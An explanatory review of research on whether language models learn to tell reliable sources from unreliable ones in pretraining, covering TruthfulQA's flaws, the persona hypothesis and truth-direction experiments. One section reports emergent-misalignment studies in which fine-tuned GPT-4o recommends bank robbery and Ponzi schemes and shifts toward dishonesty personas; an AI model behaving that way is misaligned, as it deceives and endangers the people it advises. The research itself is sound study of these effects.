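# Whether language models learn to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones during pretraining

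## What a model sees of its sources, and what it would mean to tell them apart

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text. Models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which they learn to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Most of that text comes from the web, including encyclopedias, news sites, forums, shop pages and conspiracy blogs, usually with no label to mark any of them as trustworthy. Researchers disagree about whether models learn to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones without such labels, and about how far this affects what the models store and say.

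The training objective does not depend on whether the text is true. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which gives the probability of each next token given the tokens before it. At each position in a document, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's parameters to make that token slightly more probable. If a page calls the moon landing a hoax, the procedure raises the probability of "hoax" in that context. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Developers usually then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions with good answers.

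### What is left of a source in the text

Here, a source is whoever or whatever produced a text, such as a website, a publication or an author. Developers often have a record of the source. Many training collections derive from Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages, and each page's address is readily available with the page, but standard pretraining leaves it out. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what is lost with the example of Apple's Tim Cook. The web has both jokes that Tim no longer cooks and serious biographies of him. A human reader interprets the two differently because of where they appear, while standard training treats them as samples of the same kind.

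Even when training treats every document the same way and supplies no reliability labels, the text itself contains a good deal of evidence about who wrote it. Vocabulary, spelling, subject, layout and the presence or absence of citations all give clues to its origin. Forum threads have usernames and quoted replies, while encyclopedia articles open with a definition and end with references. Some pages name their publisher in a byline or copyright line, or include their own web address.

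Andreas tested on a small scale whether prediction alone is enough for a model to learn to tell types of author apart, using a made-up encyclopedia whose authors disagree. A third of the authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another, and the rest believe both sets, including the contradictions between them. Each article has one author and no byline. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them. A linear classifier could then identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of new articles. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one type of author, the network produced that type's propositions 89% of the time.

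The experiment works because a model that can guess the author can better predict the next sentence. That should also be true of web text, although, as Andreas acknowledges, the web is far messier than lists of propositions.

### The mixture formula

The same point has a standard mathematical form:

P(next | context) = Σ over sources of P(source | context) × P(next | source, context)

The first factor on the right is the probability, given the text so far, that a particular source is writing. The second is the probability that this source would continue in a given way. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) derives a similar formula from Bayes' rule, with hidden concepts in place of sources, and argues that next-token prediction should converge on the true probabilities given enough data, an expressive enough architecture and successful optimisation. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context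 learning* (2025) includes a toy case with sequences of tosses from coins with different biases. The model isn't told which coin is being tossed, so each toss shifts its prediction towards the coins that would have made that toss likely.

The formula is only the law of total probability, though. It specifies what an ideal predictor outputs but not how the predictor computes it. A model could output the correct total probability without anything inside it that corresponds to a source.

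Some numbers help. Suppose reliable sources write 80% of the documents that deal with some true claim, and assert it 95% of the time. Unreliable sources write the other 20% and assert it 10% of the time. With no hint of who is writing, a well-trained model gives the claim

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.78.

Now put a style cue into the context, say a headline in capitals, that is four times likelier in unreliable text. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of an unreliable source by four, from 20:80 to 80:80, so its share rises to 50%. The claim falls to

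0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.525.

A cue four times as likely to appear in reliable text as in unreliable text would have raised it to 90%. The three cases differ only in the guess about the author, since the evidence for the claim and the number of documents supporting it are the same in each.

A model that was certain it was continuing an unreliable page would give the true claim 10%, and that would be the correct prediction. A model that infers its source well writes text that fits that source, whether or not the text is true. We therefore can't learn much from a false completion alone. The model may be unable to tell a conspiracy site from an encyclopedia, or it may have recognized a conspiracy site and written text to match. The 78% is ambiguous too, since a model that had only matched the claim's frequency in its training data would give the same figure.

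### Three abilities

When someone claims that a model "knows which sources to trust", they could have any of three abilities in mind.

Telling sources apart can mean recognising kinds of source, as the network in Andreas's experiment did. It distinguished the authors almost perfectly, but it could not learn which of them was right, because their propositions differed without any being more correct than the others.

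A model could also rank sources by reliability, meaning by how often their factual statements are true. The mixture formula does not require such a ranking. A model can learn what conspiracy sites write about vaccines, and separately what they write about the moon, without learning that they are wrong about both. One way to test for a ranking is to introduce a new subject and see whether the model predicts that the same sites will be wrong about that too. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes one way a model might come to hold such a ranking. The paper defines an agent as a source with its own beliefs and style, and a persona as a group of agents whose texts share features. A truthful persona is one whose agents tend to state truths across many subjects.

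The last step is to use the ranking, either during training, by storing more of what reliable sources assert, or afterwards, by giving those sources' answer when someone asks a question. This step isn't guaranteed. A model could rank every site on the web correctly and still continue a conspiracy page with more of the same claims, because its training rewarded that.

The three require different evidence. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off a model's internal activations, can show that information about the source is present, but not that it affects the output. To test that, researchers have to intervene by naming a source in the prompt, marking sources in the training data, or adding demonstrations (worked questions and answers placed before the real question), and then see whether the answers change.

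### TruthfulQA

Much of the evidence on model truthfulness comes from one benchmark, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It has 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracies. The questions are designed to elicit imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because such answers are likely in its training text. For example, when asked what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, replied that they may develop arthritis. Lin and colleagues tested their early questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without testing them. The benchmark is therefore a collection of hard cases, and scores on it are weak evidence of how truthful a model is on ordinary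 questions.

This benchmark measures the truthfulness of answers rather than the reliability of sources. It counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would get a perfect score for truthfulness. For that reason, the benchmark also grades answers on informativeness.

In 2021 the best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. The same GPT-3 was truthful on 20% with the default prompt and 12.5% with a prompt that encouraged falsehoods. Some of this spread may come from source inference, with each prompt suggesting a different author. But the prompt that encouraged truthful answers also made the model evasive. Informative answers fell from the default prompt's 98% to 63%, and answers that were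 both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%.

The benchmark became famous because larger models did worse on it. GPT-3 with 350 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) was truthful 37% of the time, against 20% for the version with 175 billion. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass, and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues attributed the result to bigger models learning the training text better, including its superstitions. As a control, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into plain trivia, and truthfulness then rose with size. That is decent evidence that the form of the questions did not cause the original result. Still, the small models did better partly because their answers were vague, and the share of answers that were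 both true and informative rose slightly with size, from 14% to 18%.

Grading free answers is expensive, so many researchers have used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. It originally set one correct answer against several wrong ones, which were often paraphrases of each other, so a model could do well by picking the odd one out. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, published in January 2025 by the benchmark's creators, offers one right and one wrong answer per question. Nearly all models scored higher on the new version, and the paper concludes that they had not been exploiting the shortcut much. This argument seems weak, because blind guessing gets 50% with two options and far less with five.

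The new version, with two options, did not close the gap either. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model on half of it, showing the model the answers without the questions. The model then picked the right answer 83% of the time on the other half. Some of that accuracy must come from real knowledge, since many of the answers are full sentences that anyone can judge without the question. A cruder audit by Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), *Judging by the Cover*, rules knowledge out because its classifier uses only six surface features of an answer, such as its length, its hedging and its count of negations. The classifier still separates true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy. Most of that signal comes from negation. According to the project page, 25% of the true answers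 open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

This flaw matters for the question of sources because debunking pages use phrasing like "No, that is a myth." A model that had learned to associate that tone with truth would do better on TruthfulQA without knowing the facts being tested, and we couldn't tell this from the score. Namjoo and colleagues partly fix this with a subset of 476 of the 790 answer pairs, on which their classifier's accuracy falls to 52.2%. Fourteen open models rank similarly on the subset and the full set, so comparisons between models look more reliable than the absolute scores.

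Training on the benchmark can also distort its scores. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), training on TruthfulQA data, with a 27.2% overlap, raised scores by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for training on other data. TruthfulQA's questions have also been public since 2021, but *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) notes that benchmarks of this type rely on models not having seen the questions before.

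With those cautions, newer models do much better. By early 2025 the benchmark's creators judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2024 model, was probably close to human level on the two-option version. A developer's comparison in *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) gives 81.9% for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and 79.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Some of this improvement reflects general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with capabilities across chat models.

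The old scaling pattern now holds only among small models. In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) compared public scores for 63 base models from 16 families. In most families, TruthfulQA scores first fall as models get better at common-sense reasoning, then rise with it past a certain size. That size ranges from 0.12 billion parameters in one family to 7 billion in another. Two families with curated training data, Phi and Qwen3, show no fall, which hints that the mix of sources matters as well as size, though Amin concedes that the Qwen generations differ in more than their data. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy rose with size in every family it tested, but models under a billion parameters scored below chance on TruthfulQA. Ignorance alone would put them at chance, so they must be drawn to the false answers.

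Base models matter most for a question about pretraining, and according to the benchmark's paper, they remain well behind chat models of similar general ability. Later stages of training therefore account for a good part of the improvement. We can't tell from the scores alone whether those stages teach truthfulness from scratch or bring out a distinction the model had already learned in pretraining.

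### Four views

Joshi and colleagues hold that a model infers from the text whether a truthful kind of author is writing and, if so, answers as that kind of author would. A second view is that the model tracks whether the statements near a given one are true. A third is that models learn during training which sources are worth remembering and store those sources' claims more readily. On the most deflationary view, models follow how often a claim appears and how well it fits with other claims, rather than reliability itself. True claims do well because they tend to appear more often and fit together better.

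## The view that models infer a truthful kind of author

Andreas used the made-up encyclopedia to illustrate a wider argument about ordinary language models. While predicting the next word, a model sometimes forms a rough, partial representation of what the writer believes, wants and intends. That representation then shapes the continuation, much as the writer's beliefs would have. Suppose a writer begins by promising the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Almost nobody believes this, so the training data contains little to copy. To continue the text plausibly, a model has to predict what else a person with such an odd belief would believe.

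Andreas cites a 2017 experiment on real text that gives the argument some support. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. Reviewers contradict each other about the same products, but a single review is usually consistent, so the data is structured roughly like the encyclopedia. After training, the value of one neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. When the researchers fixed that neuron at an extreme value, the network wrote reviews with the matching sentiment.

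Andreas also applies the idea to the TruthfulQA prompts. The prompt that encouraged truthful answers attributes them to a "Professor Smith" and contains no facts about the test questions, so it can't have raised the score by supplying answers. Andreas interprets the prompt as specifying an author who aims to inform. The result is weaker evidence for this interpretation than it seems, because the same prompt also made GPT-3 more evasive.

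Nothing so far requires a model to represent which authors are right. Andreas even argues that we shouldn't expect a model trained on authors who disagree to have beliefs of its own, only to represent the beliefs of whichever writer it is currently modelling.

### Personas, agents and text

Joshi and colleagues start by observing that no source is truthful about every subject. The US Centers for Disease Control may be a good guide to vaccines, but its pages won't help a model with tax law. A model with a general notion of truth would have to connect sources that are truthful about different subjects.

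Personas are meant to provide the connection. Joshi and colleagues assume that web text comes from a process with two levels:

agent ~ p(agent | persona)

text ~ p(text | agent)

A persona makes some agents more likely than others, and each agent makes some texts more likely than others. In the paper's example, the BBC and the *New York Times* belong to a truthful persona, and the conspiracy sites InfoWars and Before It's News belong to an untruthful one. Agents with the same persona share features such as formality or agreement with certain facts. The mixture formula now sums over personas as well as sources, so what the model has learned from pages about vaccines can change its predictions about tax law.

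The hypothesis claims that models infer the persona from the context, represent it in their activations and write text to match. It also claims that they can do this only if the truthful sources in the training data have features in common. Researchers can therefore test the hypothesis by building training data in which truthful sources share no features and checking whether the ability disappears.

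"Truthful" here means consistent with facts that most experts in the field accept. Untruthful text is plausible misinformation that people have published. The hypothesis does not cover errors that originate with the model.

### Evidence from Alpaca

Joshi and colleagues looked for an inferred persona in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. They gave it TruthfulQA questions and recorded its activations and answers. GPT-judge, a language model fine-tuned for grading, labelled each answer truthful or untruthful. The researchers trained linear probes on half of the questions to predict this label from the activations for the question alone.

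On the other half, the best probe, at layer 17, reached an F1 score of about 65%. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive calls that are right with the share of positive cases it finds. Joshi and colleagues averaged it over the two labels, weighted by how common each was, because most of Alpaca's answers were untruthful. Probes on the instruction, which is the same for every question, did no better than chance. The score rose as the model processed more of the question and peaked at the question's end. A probe on the finished answer did only slightly better than one at the end of the question.

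The probe can predict from the question whether Alpaca's answer will be true, but it needn't be detecting an inferred author. Joshi and colleagues checked whether the probe was merely detecting subjects on which Alpaca is weak. It beat chance within five of the six largest TruthfulQA categories, so subject can't be the whole explanation. They also concede that the probe probably responds to style or to false presuppositions, as in their example question about why the COVID vaccine is so deadly. A model could represent that a question is loaded without representing any author, though it's natural to treat a loaded question as evidence about who is writing, as the hypothesis does.

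Third, the probe may measure whether the model has the right answer available. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites work by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues showing that models represent the correctness of their answers before generating them. The Alpaca experiment cannot separate this explanation from an inferred author, because it did not keep the question fixed while changing who seemed to be asking it.

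The fine-tuning experiment is more persuasive. Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 164, then repeated this with false answers. The questions are largely unrelated. For example, learning that blood type has no influence on personality does not help anyone decide whether a single day's weather reflects the climate. As controls, the researchers trained on equal amounts of TriviaQA and MS MARCO, two ordinary question-answering datasets whose questions rarely have popular false answers. They also tested every model on 83 questions about misconceptions from BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, after removing any that resembled TruthfulQA's.

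| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, GPT-judge | TruthfulQA, human ratings | BIG-bench misconceptions, human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True TruthfulQA answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False TruthfulQA answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

The figures give the share of truthful answers. On TruthfulQA the change is large in both directions, and it also appeared when Joshi and colleagues held out whole categories, such as conspiracies and superstitions, from training. Training on a fifth of the questions worked about as well as training on four fifths, and 20 worked examples in the prompt gave a substantial increase, though ten did not. A model that had to learn truthfulness from scratch would presumably need more data.

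The BIG-bench results are much less impressive. Training on true answers raised the score by about five points, or roughly four questions out of 83, which could easily be chance because the confidence intervals are about ten points either side. Training on false answers made the model get about twenty fewer questions right. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that training on wrong answers in some subjects makes a model less accurate in others, but weak evidence that training on right answers makes it more accurate.

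The improvement on TruthfulQA itself may be partly due to the benchmark's bias towards negative answers, which Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, since a model could gain a lot by learning to contradict the question. The TriviaQA control also points to this explanation. Training on its true answers halved Alpaca's truthfulness in the human ratings, perhaps because a model that has practised giving short, direct answers becomes more willing to accept a false premise. Whatever the reason, the control had a further effect, when the researchers had expected it only to leave the supposed persona alone.

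Alpaca had also already been instruction-tuned. That training could have contributed to what the probe detected and the fine-tuning used, so these experiments alone can't show that pretraining is responsible.

### The arithmetic world

To connect truthfulness with pretraining data, Joshi and colleagues built an artificial world of equations and trained a four-layer network on it from scratch. An equation has the form

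agent | x op y = z

where the first token names the agent that produced it. Each operator has two readings, and a random choice makes one of them true. If an operator's true reading is addition and its false reading is subtraction, then 3 op 2 is 5 when the agent is right and 1 when it is wrong. To produce an equation, the program picks an agent, an operator and two numbers at random, then chooses a reading according to how reliable that agent is on that operator. A truthful agent uses the true reading at least 80% of the time, and an untruthful one at most 20%.

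The researchers then varied whether the truthful agents form a group. In one version of the world, agents A and B are truthful on every operator, and C and D on none. In the other, each agent is truthful on its own separate set of operators, so the true reading of each operator still appears in the data, but no agent is reliable in general. The researchers trained probes on half the operators to predict whether the network's answer would be true, and tested them on the rest. With anywhere from 8 to 20 operators, the probes scored higher when there was a truthful group. Without one, their scores varied more between runs.

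A second experiment tested whether the network would extend an agent's reliability to an operator that the agent never used in the training data. There were seven agents and four operators, but the training data showed agents D, E, F and G using only three of the operators. D was untruthful on all three, E was truthful on one, F on two and G on all three. The test was which answer the network would predict for each of these four agents on the fourth operator.

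The result depended on the other three agents, A, B and C. When A and B were truthful on all four operators and C on none, the probability of the true answer rose steadily from D to G. When A, B and C were each truthful on only two operators, there was no consistent trend. The network predicted false answers even for G, which had been truthful on everything in the training data. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to G's resemblance to A, which was also truthful on the first two operators but untruthful on the fourth.

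This is good evidence that truthful sources must have something in common, and G's failure is the most informative part of it. The network was extending the behaviour of similar agents, which looked like learning about truth when similarity happened to coincide with truthfulness. The researchers had attached the label "true" at random to one of the two readings. With the labels swapped, the same network, trained on the same data, would count as having learned an untruthful persona just as well. The experiment shows how a model could learn that sources which agree on one subject will agree on the next, but not how it would learn which sources are right.

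Joshi and colleagues also trained two probes on the trained network, one to read off the true answer to an equation and one to read off the false answer, before the network had finished writing either. For all four agents, the probes recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79%, far more often than answers to unrelated operators. The network seems to compute both answers and then output the one that fits the agent. If large models work this way, fine-tuning only has to change which answer they output, which would explain why so few examples were enough for Alpaca.

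The most obvious difference between the arithmetic experiment and real pretraining is that the network is told who is speaking, while web text seldom identifies its author so clearly. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that language models can infer the properties of agents from text, citing earlier work by Li and colleagues. Andreas's experiment also supports this reply, because the encyclopedia articles had no bylines and the network still identified the type of author. But in neither experiment does a network infer who is writing from style and then extend that author's reliability to a new subject. Joshi and colleagues also list as limitations that true and false answers in the arithmetic world are equally hard to compute and that its truthful agents agree on almost everything.

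They accept that the shared features could be superficial and that their results don't show that models have robustly learned what is true, but they argue that the transfer to new subjects makes the features "at least somewhat meaningful". They add that the hypothesis is broad enough to cover other mechanisms, such as a model learning from the verdicts of fact-checking sites. But if any feature that groups true statements counts as a persona, it's hard to say what result would refute the hypothesis. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers a direct alternative to a narrower version, in which the feature is vocabulary and style. It reports that models also acquire, more slowly, a representation of truth that does not depend on vocabulary.

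### Training on narrow wrong answers

Later work has tested whether training a model to be more or less truthful in one domain carries over to others. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports that two 7-billion-parameter chat models trained to be more factual in one domain, such as biographies, also became more factual in others, such as medicine. The trained models gave less detail and declined to answer more often, so some of the transfer may be a general tendency to claim less.

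The results on the untruthful side are more dramatic. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after they fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended the finding to wrong advice, which bears more directly on truthfulness. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any one of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, made it broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers to the same questions did not. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, the model answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

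This resembles what Joshi and colleagues saw when they trained Alpaca on false answers, but here the change extends well beyond giving false ones. A model that had only learned to write like a misinformed source would give bad advice about other subjects, but it wouldn't be expected to recommend robbing a bank.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each active on only a few inputs. From 2.1 million features, they selected the thousand whose activity had increased most after training on wrong answers. They then added each one to the activations of the original GPT-4o, a technique called steering, to see which produced misaligned answers. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", is active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters.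 Several others are active on sarcasm and satire. Subtracting these features from the misaligned models' activations made the models behave better.

Their explanation closely follows the persona hypothesis. During pretraining, the model learns many characters, some of them bad. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the characters who would give wrong answers, because strengthening them makes the training examples more probable. The model then shows more of those characters' other habits too. This could also explain why the effect is easy to undo. Training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code almost completely removed its misalignment.

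The details fit less well with a single untruthful persona. Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate. Steering it towards a feature for sarcasm and satire did reduce its accuracy. But satirists write false things on purpose and expect readers to notice, unlike the conspiracy sites in Joshi and colleagues' example. So the work supports the idea that models group authors and can switch between the groups, but it doesn't show that they group authors by accuracy.

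Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report a more direct link to factual truth. When they repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, the model also did 19.5 percentage points worse on TruthfulQA, although the insecure-code training contained no questions about the world. But of 12 open models they trained on insecure code, only two became misaligned in both runs, and each of those two has more than 200 billion parameters.

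The timing also fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' explanation. On average, the models that became misaligned had acquired 93% of the insecure-coding skill before any misalignment was detectable. If models learned to write insecure code by adopting a bad character, the skill and the character should have appeared together. Perhaps the model learns the narrow task directly and takes on the character only with further training. But Schreiber and Goldstein found the two harder to separate with medical data, and wrong advice generally seems to trigger misalignment more strongly than insecure code does.

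### Where the features come from

Most of these experiments start from models that have already had instruction training, so they don't show whether the personas come from pretraining. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) say the personas do come from pretraining. They say that pretraining teaches a model to simulate diverse characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

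*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) tested this on copies of OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its pretraining. It used persona vectors, a method from Chen and colleagues. The vector for a trait such as evil is the model's average activation for responses it writes that show the trait, minus its average activation for responses it writes that show the opposite. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. These early vectors still changed the behaviour of the finished chat model, though they pointed in a rather different direction from the final ones.

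That is strong evidence that pretraining alone produces representations of character, but none of the four traits in the study (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) is truthfulness. The traits also emerged at very different times. Evil was at full strength early on, while humour had barely emerged by the end, so we can't assume that a truthful persona, if there is one, forms as early as an evil one.

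Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features that control misalignment in four open models and searched a million web documents for the pages that activated them most. These were mainly blogs and opinion pieces on morally loaded subjects, along with descriptions of fictional villains from fan sites. The models' training data is not public, so the pages are only a stand-in for it. A page that activates a feature also did not necessarily help to create it.

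Training on the pages themselves did not reliably cause misalignment. Even after the researchers turned them into questions and answers, the highest rate of misalignment was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent about a third of the time. New questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote on the same themes caused more misalignment, up to 10.4% in a model that stayed mostly coherent. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role rather than creating a new one. If so, these experiments show which personas a model has available, but they provide little evidence about how it treats a conspiracy page in pretraining, where no assistant is speaking.

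### Mistaken authors and dishonest ones

Recent results suggest that models respond differently to mistaken sources and lying ones, which the persona hypothesis puts in the same group. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on harmless wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, at five levels of wrongness. A mild trivia error put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extreme one had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. When the wrong answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. In all four domains, the less probable the wrong answers were under the model before fine-tuning, the more misaligned it became.

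After this training, the model wrote wrong answers but still gave the true option a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think this conflict causes the misalignment. They also found that, of eight persona vectors, the model's activations had moved most along those for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, which is roughly the profile of someone who says things they don't believe.

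Wang and colleagues had found that subtly wrong advice misaligned GPT-4o slightly more than obviously wrong advice, which seems to conflict with this. The difference may come from their grading. They counted absurd or satirical replies as incoherent rather than misaligned, and obviously wrong training data produced more of these replies.

In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues took 12 facts about recent events and created two sets of training answers that asserted the same false version of each. For one set, they instructed a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the falsehood was true, along with its consequences. They removed these prompts before training, so the model being trained saw only questions and answers. It learned to state the falsehood from either set, but for 11 of the 12 facts, the answers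 based on the described world caused less misalignment. Training on those answers also usually led the model to represent the falsehood as true.

Conspiracy sites are probably closer to the coherent story, since many of their authors believe what they write and give supporting detail. On this evidence, a model might learn such a site's claims without grouping the site with liars, and might come to represent some of the claims as true. However, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models only on questions and answers, not on whole documents like those in pretraining.

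## The view that models track whether nearby statements are true

The persona hypothesis requires truthful sources to have something in common that a model can recognise. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues argue in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that a weaker condition could be enough. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. After a statement that the moon landing was a hoax, a model can then predict further falsehoods, such as a claim that the Earth is flat. It only has to compare the hoax claim with what it has already learned about the moon landing, and doesn't have to identify an author or a style of writing.

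A model's activations at each token are a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave models simple true and false statements and found that the two kinds separate along a single direction in this space, now usually called a truth direction. Probes trained to separate true from false statements on one subject also worked on others. The hypothesis is meant to explain why training a model to predict the next token would produce such a direction, which this finding left open.

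### What a model gains by tracking truth

Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial world in which each training example has four tokens:

x y x′ y′

Here x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris". Each subject has one correct attribute. For each example, the program first sets a hidden truth variable T. With probability ρ the example is true, and both attributes are correct. Otherwise the program draws both attributes at random from the full list of A attributes. Each subject and each attribute appears equally often in true and false examples, so no single token indicates T, and the only clue is whether the first attribute is correct for the first subject.

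Now consider a model that has memorised the facts and has to predict y′. The loss, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the model ignores T, it should give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and every other attribute (1 − ρ)/A. If it knows T, it can give the correct attribute a probability of 1 in true examples, and every attribute 1/A in false ones. When A is large, knowing T therefore saves −log₂ ρ bits on a true example and −log₂(1 − ρ) bits on a false one. The average saving is

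H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

which is the binary entropy of ρ, the uncertainty in a single weighted coin toss. It comes to 1 bit when half the examples are true, about 0.47 bits when 90% are, and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

About four fifths of the saving in the last case comes from the rare false examples. Knowing T saves only 0.014 bits on a true example but 6.6 bits on a false one, where it increases by a factor of a hundred the probability given to the attribute that appears. The model isn't told T, but the first statement almost reveals it, since a randomly drawn attribute is correct only one time in A.

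### How one layer can detect a false statement

To see how a network might compute this, the researchers trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It has one attention layer, which averages information from the tokens so far. After training, when the layer processes a subject, it adds the predicted attribute and subtracts the subject. When it processes an attribute, it adds the subject that the attribute belongs to and subtracts the attribute.

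Suppose all four of these contributions have strength 1. After "the capital of France" and "Paris", the layer has added and subtracted both Paris and the capital of France, so everything cancels. After "the capital of France" and "Rome", nothing cancels, and the layer is left with Paris and the capital of Italy added, and the capital of France and Rome subtracted. More generally, if the subject terms have strengths α₁ and α₂ and the attribute terms have strengths β₁ and β₂, the squared length of the combined contribution is larger by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂ after a mismatch than after a match.

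Layer normalisation, a standard component, then rescales the activation vector to a fixed length. A true statement leaves a shorter vector than a false one, so normalisation enlarges the prediction for the second subject more. The larger scores produce sharper probabilities, which makes the model more confident. After a false statement, the leftover "Paris" also gets exactly the same score as the correct answer for the second subject, so the model gives both answers equal probability.

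Normalisation creates the truth direction too. Before it, the vector for a statement is the sum of a subject part and an attribute part. Swapping the cities in the true pairs France–Paris and Italy–Rome gives two false pairs. The vectors for the true pairs have the same sum as the vectors for the false pairs, so no linear score can put both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it. After normalisation the sums differ, because the true vectors were shorter and grew more. Even a coordinate that began with the same value for every statement is now larger for the true ones, and a linear probe can detect the difference.

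### Facts first, truth later

A model can't detect a mismatch before it has learned the facts, so training should have two phases. Ravfogel and colleagues found both when they trained all the parts of a one-layer model on 512 subjects, with 99% of the examples true. Within 1,000 batches, the model had memorised the facts and predicted the correct attribute with near certainty, even in false examples. A truth direction appeared quite abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model's predictions in false examples became less confident.

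Making false examples rarer delayed the second phase but did not prevent it, even when only one example in a thousand was false. With no false examples, the direction never appeared in this model, which learned to attend only to the current subject because the earlier statement provided no useful information.

The researchers repeated the experiment with ordinary small transformers of up to nine layers and English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements. They paired true sentences with true ones and false with false, and memorisation again came first. Each model learned only one type of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would treat a false statement about one subject as a reason to doubt statements about another.

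For evidence from real pretraining, they used Pythia-6.9B, an open model that EleutherAI released with copies saved throughout its training. They gave each copy sequences of four statements, with the first three either all true or all false, and tested whether a probe could tell the two kinds of context apart. The table gives the probe's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true context above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows how much higher the model's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, was for the final word after false context than after true context.

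| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUC | Extra uncertainty after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

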